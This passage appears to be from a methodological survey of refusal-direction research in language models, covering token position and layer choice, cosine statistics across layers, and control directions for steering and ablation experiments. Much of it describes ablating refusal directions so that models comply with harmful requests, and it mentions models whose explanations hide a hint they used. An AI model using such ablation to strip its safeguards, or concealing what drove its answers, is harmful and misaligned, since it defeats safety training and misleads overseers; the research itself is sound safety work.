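Researchers often try every position and keep the one that scores best. *COSMIC* shows how the last token can score best for the wrong reason. It tests directions from the last five positions at each layer, adding each one while the model processes harmless prompts and ablating it while the model processes harmful ones. It then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the activations at the first token of the reply resemble those for the opposite kind of prompt. The score is the sum of the two similarities, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

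In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity after ablation peaked between layers 25 and 35 for the four earlier positions. For position −1, it rose sharply in later layers, although directions from those layers may not change whether the model refuses. The paper's explanation is that position −1 is right next to the token used to measure success. An intervention there can alter the late activations at that token without affecting the earlier processing that leads to refusal.

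To remove these false positives, *COSMIC* finds the best-scoring layer for each of the four earlier positions and takes the median of those layers, once for ablation and once for addition. It then discards any direction from position −1 whose layer is above both medians. It also keeps the limits on layers and side effects that Arditi and colleagues use.

The filter assumes that refusal appears at about the same depth at every position. This is reasonable for finding a direction that steers well, but it would be circular in a test of whether the last token holds something different, because a real refusal signal that forms late and only at position −1 would look like a false positive. Generating full replies to new prompts under the intervention is a better way to distinguish a real signal from a false positive.

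Even a sound search may not identify one special position. The paper lists the choices produced by its own score and by the output-based rule of Arditi and colleagues.

| Model | Output-based rule (position, layer) | *COSMIC* score (position, layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5, 25 | −5, 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5, 11 | −5, 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5, 12 | −1, 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3, 50 | −3, 49 |
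| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, 15 | −1, 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1, 23 | −2, 23 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, 14 | −4, 14 |

The two rules choose different positions in three of the seven models, but the layers they choose never differ by more than one. Since the resulting directions generally steer about equally well, several positions probably give usable directions in these models, and small differences in the score determine which one each rule selects.

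Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found the same instability in nearly identically trained models. They took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and gave each the same safety training four times with the examples in a different order. In each of the resulting 12 models, they tested directions from 16 layers and seven post-instruction positions, using the selection rule of Arditi and colleagues with small changes. The best directions in the four versions of one pretrained model were at positions −6, −2, −1 and −2. The combination of layer and position that passed the rule's filters in the most models, layer 11 at position −2, passed in only five of the 12.

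Using that layer and position for every model worked well for two of the three pretrained models. In their eight versions, ablation raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from under 30% to between 90% and 95%. In the four versions of the third, the share rose only to between 43% and 51%, compared with at least 95% at each version's own best layer and position. Noise from the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap, since prompt scores along directions from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.993. The layer often changed along with the position, so the results don't isolate the effect of the token. But they show that a position that works in one model may be a poor choice for another with the same architecture and training data.

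### Changing the source text and the read-out together

The effect of changing which token the activation is read from depends on the surrounding text. Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) built steering vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry, giving nonsensical answers or refusing. The source text contained a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. From each text they took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A judge model counted a reply as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

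The table shows success rates at the best combination of layers and steering strength. The overall figures are averages over several ways of constructing the vector, while the refusal figures are for a vector computed as a difference in means.

| Source text | Read-out | All targets, average of three models | Refusal only, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last token | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Prompt | Average | 33.3% | 5.0% |
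| Prompt and answer | Last token | 24.8% | 3.7% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 42.6% | 47.5% |
| Answer | Last token | 21.6% | 62.5% |
| Answer | Average | 19.8% | 42.5% |

Reading the activation from the last token works better than averaging over tokens when the text is a prompt alone, but worse when an answer follows the prompt. Ye and colleagues explain that the model is about to produce the behaviour at the end of the prompt but has finished by the end of the answer. An average over the answer still includes tokens at which the model was continuing the behaviour. The prompt's last token outperformed the average across an answer alone by 20 to 29 percentage points even when the team chose the settings on one set of questions and measured success on another, so its advantage didn't come only from searching for the best settings.

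The refusal results fit this explanation only partly. Adding an answer to the prompt reduced success at the last token from 53.7% to 3.7%, as the explanation predicts. But the last token of a refusal without any prompt did best, with 50 successes on 80 questions compared with 43 for the prompt's last token. The difference is small, but the explanation predicts a weak vector from a finished refusal. The target also differs from the usual refusal direction, because the source prompts told the model to refuse every question, harmful or not.

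To test their explanation more directly, the team computed a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors averaged over prompts and answers. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama. Vectors from finished answers therefore seem to work partly because they share a component with vectors from just before the answer.

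Another experiment used tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors read just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. But the text before the answer contained an instruction, worked examples or both, while the text with the answer contained only a single pair such as "big" and "small", so the comparison varied both where the activation was read and how clearly the text specified the task.

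Even an activation from the right token contains a lot of unrelated information about the nearby text. The team compared full prompts with copies that kept only the final question and the start of the answer, and found that their last-token activations had average cosines of 0.55 to 0.82. Subtracting the shortened copy's activation raised the success of averaged vectors in Gemma to 86.3%, from 60.1% with activations on ordinary contrasting prompts subtracted instead. A contrast between positions should also use prompt pairs that end the same way, so that the effect of the text just before the read-out token cancels.

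Reading from the reply makes it even harder to isolate the effect of position. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of replies. Their harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful replies minus the mean for benign ones, and their refusal direction is the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful replies. The mean for harmful replies appears in both with opposite signs, which on its own would push the cosine towards −0.5. The measured cosine in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. They call the directions near-orthogonal at layer 27, but because the shared mean pushes the cosine down, 0.27 suggests a substantial positive relationship.

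### Artefact or different variables

The direction may change between positions because the model stores different variables at each, such as the harmfulness of the request at one position and the decision to refuse at another. It may also change because the positions differ in ways unrelated to either variable.

The final token of the request is an obvious source of such an artefact. One harmful request that Zhao and colleagues print ends "avoid getting caught" without a full stop, while the harmless Alpaca prompts that *COSMIC* prints all end in a full stop or question mark. Suppose a share p of the harmful requests and a share q of the harmless ones end in punctuation. The difference in means at that token then contains roughly

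(p − q) × (average activation at punctuation − average activation at words)

which would be there even if the model had no representation of harm. The post-instruction tokens are identical across prompts, so they don't have this problem directly, although attention can still carry information about the punctuation forward. Giving every request the same ending removes the difference.

A low cosine between directions read at different positions may also be normal for any concept in the model. To check, the researcher can repeat the comparison with an unrelated contrast, such as cooking questions and sport questions. If those directions also have a cosine of 0.1 between the end of the request and the end of the template, the low value for harmful and harmless prompts is not evidence of separate variables, because the model might store the same information along different directions at different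 tokens.

| Test | Result that favours an artefact or a single variable | Result that favours different variables |
|---|---|---|
| Give every request the same ending | The cosine between positions rises sharply | The cosine stays low |
| Compare positions using an unrelated contrast | Its cosines are just as low | Its cosines are clearly higher |
| Score the same harmful and harmless prompts, refused and accepted, at both positions | Both positions order the four groups alike | One position follows harmfulness and the other follows refusal |
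| Correlate the two positions' scores within each group | The correlation is high | The correlation is low |
| Add both directions at the same tokens | The effects become alike | The effects remain opposite in the reply-inversion task |

The correlations need to be computed separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because any two directions that separate the two groups will give correlated scores across the full set. A high correlation within a group would be good evidence that both positions carry the same variable, even if the directions are perpendicular. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because topic and phrasing can affect the scores at one position and not the other.

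An artefact could explain the low cosine and part of the clustering, but differences in punctuation or source seem unlikely to produce opposite answers in the reply-inversion task. On current evidence, the two directions more likely represent different variables in the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Their experiment would be more convincing if the effects remained opposite when both directions were added at the same tokens.

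## One layer, all layers or a few coordinates

A researcher has to decide how much of the network to read, as well as which token. "The full hidden state" can mean every coordinate at one layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B), the activations of all layers joined into one vector (131,072 numbers), or a score computed at each layer and then averaged (32 scores). These options can produce very different results for the same two directions.

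### What each version can detect

| What the researcher uses | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates at one layer | A difference at that depth, even one spread over many coordinates | Anything that appears only earlier or later |
| All layers joined | A pattern across layers that is too weak to see at any one of them | A difference confined to layers where the vectors are short |
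| A score averaged over layers | A modest effect at most depths | A strong effect at a few layers, or effects with opposite signs |

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows what testing a single layer can miss. It studies two refusal-related directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one tied to harmful content and the other to self-referential requests. Ablating them at layer 20 has different effects, but the paper points out that this fits either two independent refusal circuits or two classifiers earlier in the network. At layer 9, ablating the self-reference direction already had a moderate effect on self-referential requests (+0.35), while ablating the harmful-content direction had almost no effect (+0.05). The harmful-content direction began to matter at layer 20. At layer 31, ablating it also changed the wording of replies, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the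 request was dangerous.

Training a probe on several layers joined together doesn't always improve it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains linear probes to detect whether a model has been exposed to instructions planted in the material it reads. The average AUROC was 0.964 with one layer and 0.956 with three adjacent layers joined. Adjacent layers contain largely the same information, so joining them probably gave the probe more parameters to fit but little new information.

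If a probe is 95% accurate at four of 32 layers and at chance (50%) at the rest, its average accuracy is only 56%. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) therefore reports the peak accuracy and the depth at which it occurs, alongside the average.

Positive and negative cosines cancel when they are averaged. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* avoids this by averaging absolute cosines, but the average for random directions is then above zero (about 0.8/√d, or 0.012 with 4,096 coordinates). The order of the steps also matters, since in that study averaging the cosines gave a result that differed about eightfold from averaging the vectors over layers and then taking one cosine.

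The same study checks whether its averages hide differences between layers. Across 1,296 cosines between pairs of directions, the methods used to build each pair explained 60% of the variation, and relative depth explained only another 4.5%. Directions that moved the model's self-reports were nearly perpendicular to those that moved its behaviour at every depth tested, so an average describes that comparison well. But among the directions that moved self-reports, cosines rose until about halfway through the network.

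### The cosine of two joined vectors

Let aₗ and bₗ be the two difference vectors at layer l, and let cₗ be their cosine. The dot product of the joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, and their squared lengths also add up across layers. Therefore

joined cosine = Σ |aₗ| |bₗ| cₗ / √(Σ |aₗ|² × Σ |bₗ|²)

If the two vectors have the same length as each other at every layer, this is an average of the layer cosines, weighted by squared length. Suppose there are two layers, where both vectors have lengths 1 and 10, and the cosines are 0.8 and 0.1. The joined cosine is

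(1 × 1 × 0.8 + 10 × 10 × 0.1) / (1 + 100) = 10.8 / 101 ≈ 0.107

The plain average is 0.45. The second layer has 99% of the weight, so the strong agreement at the first layer has almost no effect on the joined cosine.

Such differences in length are normal. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth, as expected when every layer adds to a running sum. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that activations in a two-billion-parameter model have a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. If the difference vectors grew in proportion, layer 24 would have 6.3 times the weight of layer 22.

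The joined cosine can also be low when the directions are identical at every layer. If a has length 1 at one layer and 10 at another, b has lengths 10 and 1 at those layers, and both per-layer cosines are 1, the joined cosine is (10 + 10) / 101 = 0.20. The weights on the per-layer cosines add up to less than 1 because the two vectors are long at different layers.

Scaling each layer's vectors to length one before joining them solves both problems, and makes the joined cosine equal to the plain average of the layers' cosines. But it gives equal weight to layers where the prompt sets barely differ and layers where they differ a lot. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* instead divides each layer's refusal vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. This corrects for the growth of the residual stream but still gives more weight to layers with stronger contrasts. Researchers who use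 a joined cosine should choose the scaling before seeing the result, and also report the cosine at each layer.

### Why joining layers doesn't multiply the coordinates

Joining L layers gives vectors with L × d coordinates, but the layers are not independent. The activation at layer 13, for example, is the activation at layer 12 plus whatever layer 13 adds. The chance level is therefore not 1/√(Ld), which for Llama 3 8B would be 0.0028, compared with 0.0156 for a single layer.

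Suppose two unrelated directions pass through all 32 layers unchanged. Their cosine is the same at every layer, so averaging over layers doesn't make it less variable, and the chance level is still 0.0156. A joined cosine of 0.01 would then be 0.6 standard deviations from zero, although the formula for L × d coordinates would give 3.6.

Real directions change between layers, so the truth is somewhere in between. For vectors scaled to length one at each layer, applying the same random rotation to every version of one direction gives

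standard deviation = 1/√(d × Lₑ), where Lₑ = L² / Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)(bᵢ · bⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of layers i and j, including i = j. Lₑ equals L if either direction's versions at different layers are perpendicular to each other, and 1 if both directions are the same at every layer.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use a formula of the same form to measure how much the activations at different layers overlap. They replace the product of cosines with a similarity score for the whole pattern of activations across 10,000 text passages. Even if every layer added an equally large update unrelated to the others, the score for an earlier layer i and a later layer j would be i/j, and the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers L. They measured effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30 in models with at least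 seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers.

They warn that effective depth isn't strictly an effective sample size, and that a low value doesn't mean the model wastes its layers. Effective depth also describes activations rather than differences between means, so it can't simply replace Lₑ in the formula above. But it is strong evidence against treating the 32 layers as independent.

The formula is still too optimistic for real activations because their effective dimension is usually far below d. Unrelated contrasts give a better baseline if the researcher computes each control direction at all layers from the same prompts, then scales and joins the per-layer vectors as for the direction under test.

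### Starting from a layer-by-layer matrix

A matrix of cosines shows much more than a single cosine computed over all layers joined together. Entry (i, j) is the cosine between the first direction at layer i and the second at layer j. If both directions use the same prompts, each is computed from a separate half. The matrix shows how far a direction persists through the network when the two directions are versions of the same one. When they are different directions, the diagonal shows at which layers they are similar.

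Entries far from the diagonal are harder to interpret. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* treats directions from different depths as comparable because the residual stream is additive. In Gemma-3 12B, three of its steering vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, even though they came from layers between 12 and 41. High values like these are informative, but a low value could mean either that the directions represent different things or that the model represents the same thing along another direction at the later layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes an example of the second case, where the network's coordinate frame rotates with depth. Comparing both directions at the same layer avoids the problem if they rotate together.

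The researcher should compare each diagonal entry with control directions from that layer, because a cosine of 0.2 may be exceptional at one layer and ordinary at another. Scaling the vectors and computing a joined cosine makes sense only after this comparison. As a check, the researcher can remove the few coordinates or principal components with the most variance from the directions and their controls, and repeat the comparison. This kind of check reversed one of Gahtan and colleagues' results. In their default analysis, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of 16 models with an effective depth above the value for unrelated updates, by about 18%. When they removed the leading components or corrected for unusually large activations, its effective depth was 27% to 42% below that value.

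If the final test uses only one layer, the researcher should choose it on separate prompts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* chose the layer where ablation worked best on the same 512 test prompts it used for its main results, although it also had 463 validation prompts. The bias is probably small with so many test prompts, but choosing the layer on the validation prompts would have avoided it. Reporting a single best layer can also suggest more precision than the data support. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) resamples its data to get a 95% interval for the best layer. Relative depth is more useful than layer number for comparing models, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

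### Whether half the coordinates are enough

A direction might also depend on only some of the coordinates within a layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity* tests this in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. It finds the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, and uses only those coordinates to calculate how much of the direction to remove from each activation. That set contains 51% to 54% of the coordinates, and the restricted ablation is 97% to 102% as effective as the full one. The paper concludes that refusal is concentrated in certain coordinates of the residual stream.

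The share of coordinates is weak evidence for this, because a random direction would give almost the same share. If a direction's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the largest 55% account for 95% of its squared length, and the largest 12% account for half. In the paper, the largest 10% or so accounted for half, so the refusal directions are only slightly more concentrated than random ones.

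The paper's control rotates the refusal direction at random and selects the same number of its largest coordinates. The attack then succeeded 0.6% to 11.2% as often as with full ablation. But the control rotates only the direction, not the activations, so the result is a random direction, and ablating it would probably fail even with every coordinate included. A fairer control would rotate the activations along with the direction, select the largest coordinates in the rotated system, and rotate the result back. If this worked as well as selecting from the model's own coordinates, those coordinates would have no special role.

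### One direction everywhere or one for each layer

Arditi and colleagues ablate a single direction at every layer. Several replications in blog posts and project pages examine whether one direction is enough. They use small models and simple scoring, so small differences between their results mean little.

In *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, the refusal directions from the middle and late layers were all similar. The author ablated each layer's direction throughout the network and had a language model score the replies to 100 harmful prompts as 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance. The best direction, from layer 15, gave an average of 0.91. A companion page, *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, applies the same method. In that model, only directions from nearby layers were similar, and the best one, from layer 9, gave an average of 0.21.

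The author also tested five other models.

| Model | Best average compliance with one direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 0.96 |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2B | about 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.80 |
| Phi-3-mini | about 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 0.15 |

Size doesn't explain the contrast, since one direction works well in three models smaller than Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal training may matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make ablation less effective, but it doesn't show that Llama 3.2 was trained this way.

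In Llama-3.2-1B, the author also removed the whole subspace spanned by the directions from layers 7 to 10. Average compliance rose to about 0.36, and adding layers 13 to 15 made little difference. Either refusal in this model involves more than these directions, or the directions are poor estimates of the ones that matter. The author also describes the geometry inconsistently, first saying that similarity falls off quickly between layers and later calling it high.

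Ablation did not work best at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to separate. The gap between the two sets was 6.84 standard deviations at layer 15 and 6.05 at layer 9. At layer 14 the gap was 6.58, but ablation gave an average compliance of only 0.11.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about the same model. Using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, it reports a correlation of 0.945 between separability and the effect of steering. Subtracting the refusal direction removed refusal at layer 13 but had no effect at layer 0. However, the steering results cover only eight layers, and steering did almost nothing at four early ones, so much of the correlation comes from the contrast between early and late layers. Separability may therefore help rule out layers without being good for choosing among the rest. The difference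 in interventions may explain why refusal disappeared in this study but mostly survived in the other, since subtracting a fixed vector, unlike ablation, can push the projection below its normal level for harmless prompts.

Another informal replication compares one direction with a separate direction for each layer. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 harmless ones from Alpaca. The author tested 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal keywords. A lower refusal score means the model is less inclined to refuse.

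| Ablation | Replies without refusal keywords | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at all layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The author read the remaining replies under the first two methods and found that they were compliant too, but contained words such as "illegal" or "cannot". All three methods are therefore close to the maximum, and we can't tell from the reply counts which works best. Layer 12's direction does best on the refusal scores, by a wide margin. A direction computed at each layer fits that layer's prompts better by construction, but it didn't suppress refusal better.

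The third row does not establish the author's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. If the directions at layers 12 and 13 are similar, ablation at layer 13 removes most of what the skipped ablation left behind. The result would then be the same whether the model computes refusal separately at many layers or computes it once and passes it on. Skipping a whole block of layers would be more informative than skipping one.

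### Independent confirmation or one signal carried forward

Similar directions at 15 layers look like 15 confirmations of the same finding. But if mₗ is the difference in means at layer l, and uₗ is the difference between the two prompt sets in what the next layer adds, then

mₗ₊₁ = mₗ + uₗ

If uₗ is perpendicular to mₗ and a fifth as long, the next layer adds nothing along the existing direction, but the cosine between mₗ and mₗ₊₁ is still 1/√(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.98. Similarity can also persist across many layers. If every layer adds an equally long and unrelated difference, the directions at layers 16 and 32 have a cosine of √(16/32) ≈ 0.71.

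Raw activations show the same persistence. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between adjacent late layers, and *OrthoRank* (2025) finds in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B that similarity falls as the gap between layers widens. The architecture would therefore produce roughly this kind of block of similar refusal directions from one early signal. Low similarity between nearby layers needs more explanation. In the study of risk-taking, most steering directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away, so the layers in between must have added a large new component or cancelled part of the old one.

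There is some direct evidence that models carry signals forward from earlier layers to later ones. *Component and Dimension Sparsity* finds that in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, one early attention component contributes more to the refusal direction than many components closer to the layer where the direction is read, despite being seven to ten layers earlier. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studies how Gemma-2-9B handles conflicts between its prompt and what it learned in training. Adding a feature vector from layer 28 at earlier layers had a similar effect to adding it at layer 28.

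Later layers could also reinforce the signal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity* measures how much each component's output contributes along the final refusal direction, and finds that several layers contribute. However, the refusal direction is the sum of what all the earlier components add, so their contributions must be positive on average even if the components have nothing in common. To test for reinforcement, the researcher should instead compare each component's contribution with the sum of the others. If contributions from different layers still align more than the controls do, the layers provide some independent support for the direction.

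To test whether later layers recompute the signal, a researcher can ablate the direction at every token in every layer up to layer 12, leave the later layers alone, and measure the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along each later layer's own direction. If the gap stays small, the later layers mostly relied on the signal that the ablation removed. If the gap returns, they can rebuild the signal from other information.

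A simpler version of this test exists for Qwen 1.8B. A co-author on the original refusal paper reported in a forum discussion that ablating the direction only at layers 14 to 17 was about as effective as ablating it at all layers. The later layers evidently didn't restore refusal on their own, so in this model their similar directions are better counted as one finding than as several.

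## Comparing interventions with control directions

Steering and ablation give the later layers activations that the model would not normally produce, and these activations can change its behaviour whatever the direction represents. Researchers therefore compare the effect of the target direction with the effects of control directions. The comparison is most informative when the controls disturb the model about as much as the target direction does.

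### A decision rule fixed in advance

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reports that even a random vector changes a model's behaviour if it is large enough. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026), a small reproduction of the work by Arditi and colleagues, therefore ran every test twice, once with the refusal direction and once with a random vector of the same length.

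Leung wrote the decision rule into the code before running any model. Ablation had to lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts by at least 0.5 compared with no intervention, and by at least 0.25 compared with ablating the random direction. Steering had to raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts by the same two margins. The margins are wide because Leung detected refusals by their opening phrases, which is a crude measure.

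The rule also required the model to refuse at least half of the harmful prompts before any intervention. Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40%, so no intervention could have lowered its refusal rate by 50 percentage points. Leung recorded the model as untestable instead of relaxing the threshold, and moved on to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Refusal rate | No intervention | Refusal direction | Random direction |
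|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, ablation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless prompts, steering | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

Both tests passed easily, and a second run with newly sampled prompts gave similar results. The steering comparison is fair in that both vectors have the same length. The ablation comparison is weaker, because the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction, not on the vector's length. Ablating a random direction typically changes the activation by about 1/√d of its length, or 2.6% for this model's 1,536 coordinates. Ablating the refusal direction probably removes much more. The result shows that ablating a random direction doesn't stop refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal would survive losing as much of the activation as ablating the refusal direction removes.

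A single random direction also doesn't show how much random directions differ. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* has the same limitation, and its results show why researchers should also report the comparison with no intervention. At one of its lower strengths, steering upwards had a significant effect compared with the random direction, but not compared with no steering. At higher strengths, the random direction itself lowered the outcome, which makes upward steering look more effective than it is when the random direction is the only comparison.

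### Vector length and the size of the edit

The simplest way to match strength in steering is to give every control vector the same length as the target vector. This length is the size of the edit to the activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides the length by the average length of the activations at the steered layer, which makes strengths easier to compare across layers and models.

Random control directions are not enough, even if they have the same length as the target direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steers with function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the target vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target's effect was 0.544 and the random direction's was 0.175. That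 comparison alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the target, but three structured comparison directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

When an intervention removes or replaces part of an activation, the size of the edit depends on the activation as well as the direction. Ablating a unit-length direction v changes the activation x by |x · v|. If x has length 100 and a cosine of 0.3 with v, the size of the edit is 30. Ablating a random direction from the same activation in 4,096 dimensions typically changes it by about 1.6.

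*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. As a control, it used planes spanned by two random directions, and these rotations had little or no effect in five of the six models. But a rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane. In d dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/d of the activation's squared length, or about 0.05% when d is 4,096. The control rotations therefore probably made much smaller edits than the target rotation, so their weak effect is unsurprising.

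Researchers can scale the control's edit to the same size as the target's. If they leave the sizes unequal, they should at least report them.

### Matching the change in the output

Two edits of the same size can disturb a model very differently, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A stricter match therefore uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, p, and with it, q:

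KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t. The KL divergence is 0 if the intervention doesn't change their probabilities. With natural logarithms, changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50–50 to 71–29 gives a KL divergence of about 0.1.

Researchers measure this on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. They then lengthen or shorten each vector until all of them cause the same divergence there. For small interventions, *SteerCheck* gives the approximation

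KL ≈ ½ c² k

where c is the length of the added vector and k measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to its direction. To reach a divergence of 0.1, a direction with k = 0.2 needs a vector of length 1, while one with k = 0.002 needs a vector of length 10. If the target still changes the behaviour more than the controls do, the reason can't be that it disrupts unrelated text more.

| What the researcher matches | What can still differ |
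|---|---|
| Vector length | How sensitive the output is to the direction and, for ablation, the size of the edit |
| Size of the edit | How sensitive the output is to the direction |
| KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Vector length, and so how far the activations move from their usual range |

The KL match also depends on which unrelated prompts the researcher chooses and how many output tokens they examine. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses 48 prompts from its six other behaviours and accepts a control if its divergence is within 10% of the target's. Such a match was possible for 94.7% of attempted controls.

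The controls in that study had average gains close to zero, but individual controls could still have had an effect. The study steers each behaviour both up and down, and counts a change in the intended direction as a gain. A random vector that always raised the score would therefore produce a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down, and the two would largely cancel. With only 20 random draws per setting, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the paper treats comparisons with individual settings as descriptive.

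### SteerCheck's results on Qwen3-14B

*SteerCheck* tests its vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using the 960 control directions from the section on baselines. It scales every vector so that the KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. The outcome is how strongly the model prefers one of two given answers, measured as the difference between their logits (the scores it converts into probabilities). The target vector raises this difference by an average of 4.23.

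The isotropic directions raised it by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the target direction's effect. Since a random direction and its reverse are equally likely, any effect that reverses with the direction should average out to zero. This average increase must therefore come from an effect that doesn't depend on the direction's sign, such as a tendency to favour one answer whenever something disturbs the activations.

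Nearly all of the target's effect depends on the sign of the direction. The target changed the score by +4.23, and its exact negation, at the same KL divergence, changed it by −3.90. The two signs share an effect of (4.23 − 3.90)/2 = 0.17, or 4% of the target's effect, so it would be wrong to conclude that 26.5% of that effect is generic.

The same check can show that steering is disturbing the model in a general way. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score of free-form answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Simple movement along a hallucination direction therefore can't explain the increase.

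*SteerCheck* also groups its directions by their cosine with the target.

| Average cosine with the target | Share of the target's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions whose cosine with the target is near 0.3 have only 9% of their squared length along it, but produce about 73% of its effect. Their average effect of 3.07 is also well above the isotropic baseline's 95th percentile of 2.35. Outperforming random directions therefore doesn't show that a direction is the best one, or even close to it.

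The table doesn't show the effect of changing only the cosine. Isotropic directions never come close to 0.3, so the directions in that group all come from the top principal components or from sign-randomized pairs, and they may be effective partly for reasons other than their cosine.

The study had set its pass criteria in advance, at a 1% error rate with a correction for the three kinds of control.

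| Control directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls at or above the target | Corrected p-value | Target passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Sign-randomized pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | No |

The target failed narrowly against sign-randomized pairs, and all four controls that beat it closely resemble it, but the study still did not meet its own standard for a specific effect. The target also failed a second requirement, which concerned the questions where steering worked worst. Steering lowered the score by 1.5 or more on about 5% of the 128 questions, which was no better than any of the three kinds of control. The study doesn't establish how reliably this test would detect a real difference, so the failure is weak evidence that no difference exists. The criteria can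 be met, though, since vectors for continuing English text in French later passed against all three kinds of control in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Another experiment tested whether vectors against sycophancy improve factual accuracy or just make the model disagree. It used 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. The experiment covered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with two scoring methods for each. Steering increased the model's preference for the correct answer when the user was wrong in all four cases, but decreased it when the user was right in three of them. This looks more like opposition to the user than factual correction. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because a vector for disagreement can beat random directions as easily as a vector for accuracy can.

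The profile by cosine covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, with a vector built in one way. The researchers calculated the cosines after seeing the main results. The 26.5% and 73% figures may be quite different for refusal, so they are not suitable as correction factors elsewhere.

### A scrambled direction that nearly matched the target

Eftekharizadeh shows how a result can pass one control and fail another. In this multiple-choice study, described in the section on baselines, the models saw a misleading hint presented as an expert's answer, and they explained their answers after choosing. The hint made the three main models choose the hinted option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned it. The question is whether the computation behind the explanations uses the hint anyway.

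In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained about 95% of the variation in how activations differed between two hints on new questions. Eftekharizadeh ablated the relevant direction at the last token before the answer, then measured the shift in the model's next-token probabilities just before the explanation. The shift was scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means the same shift as changing the hint itself.

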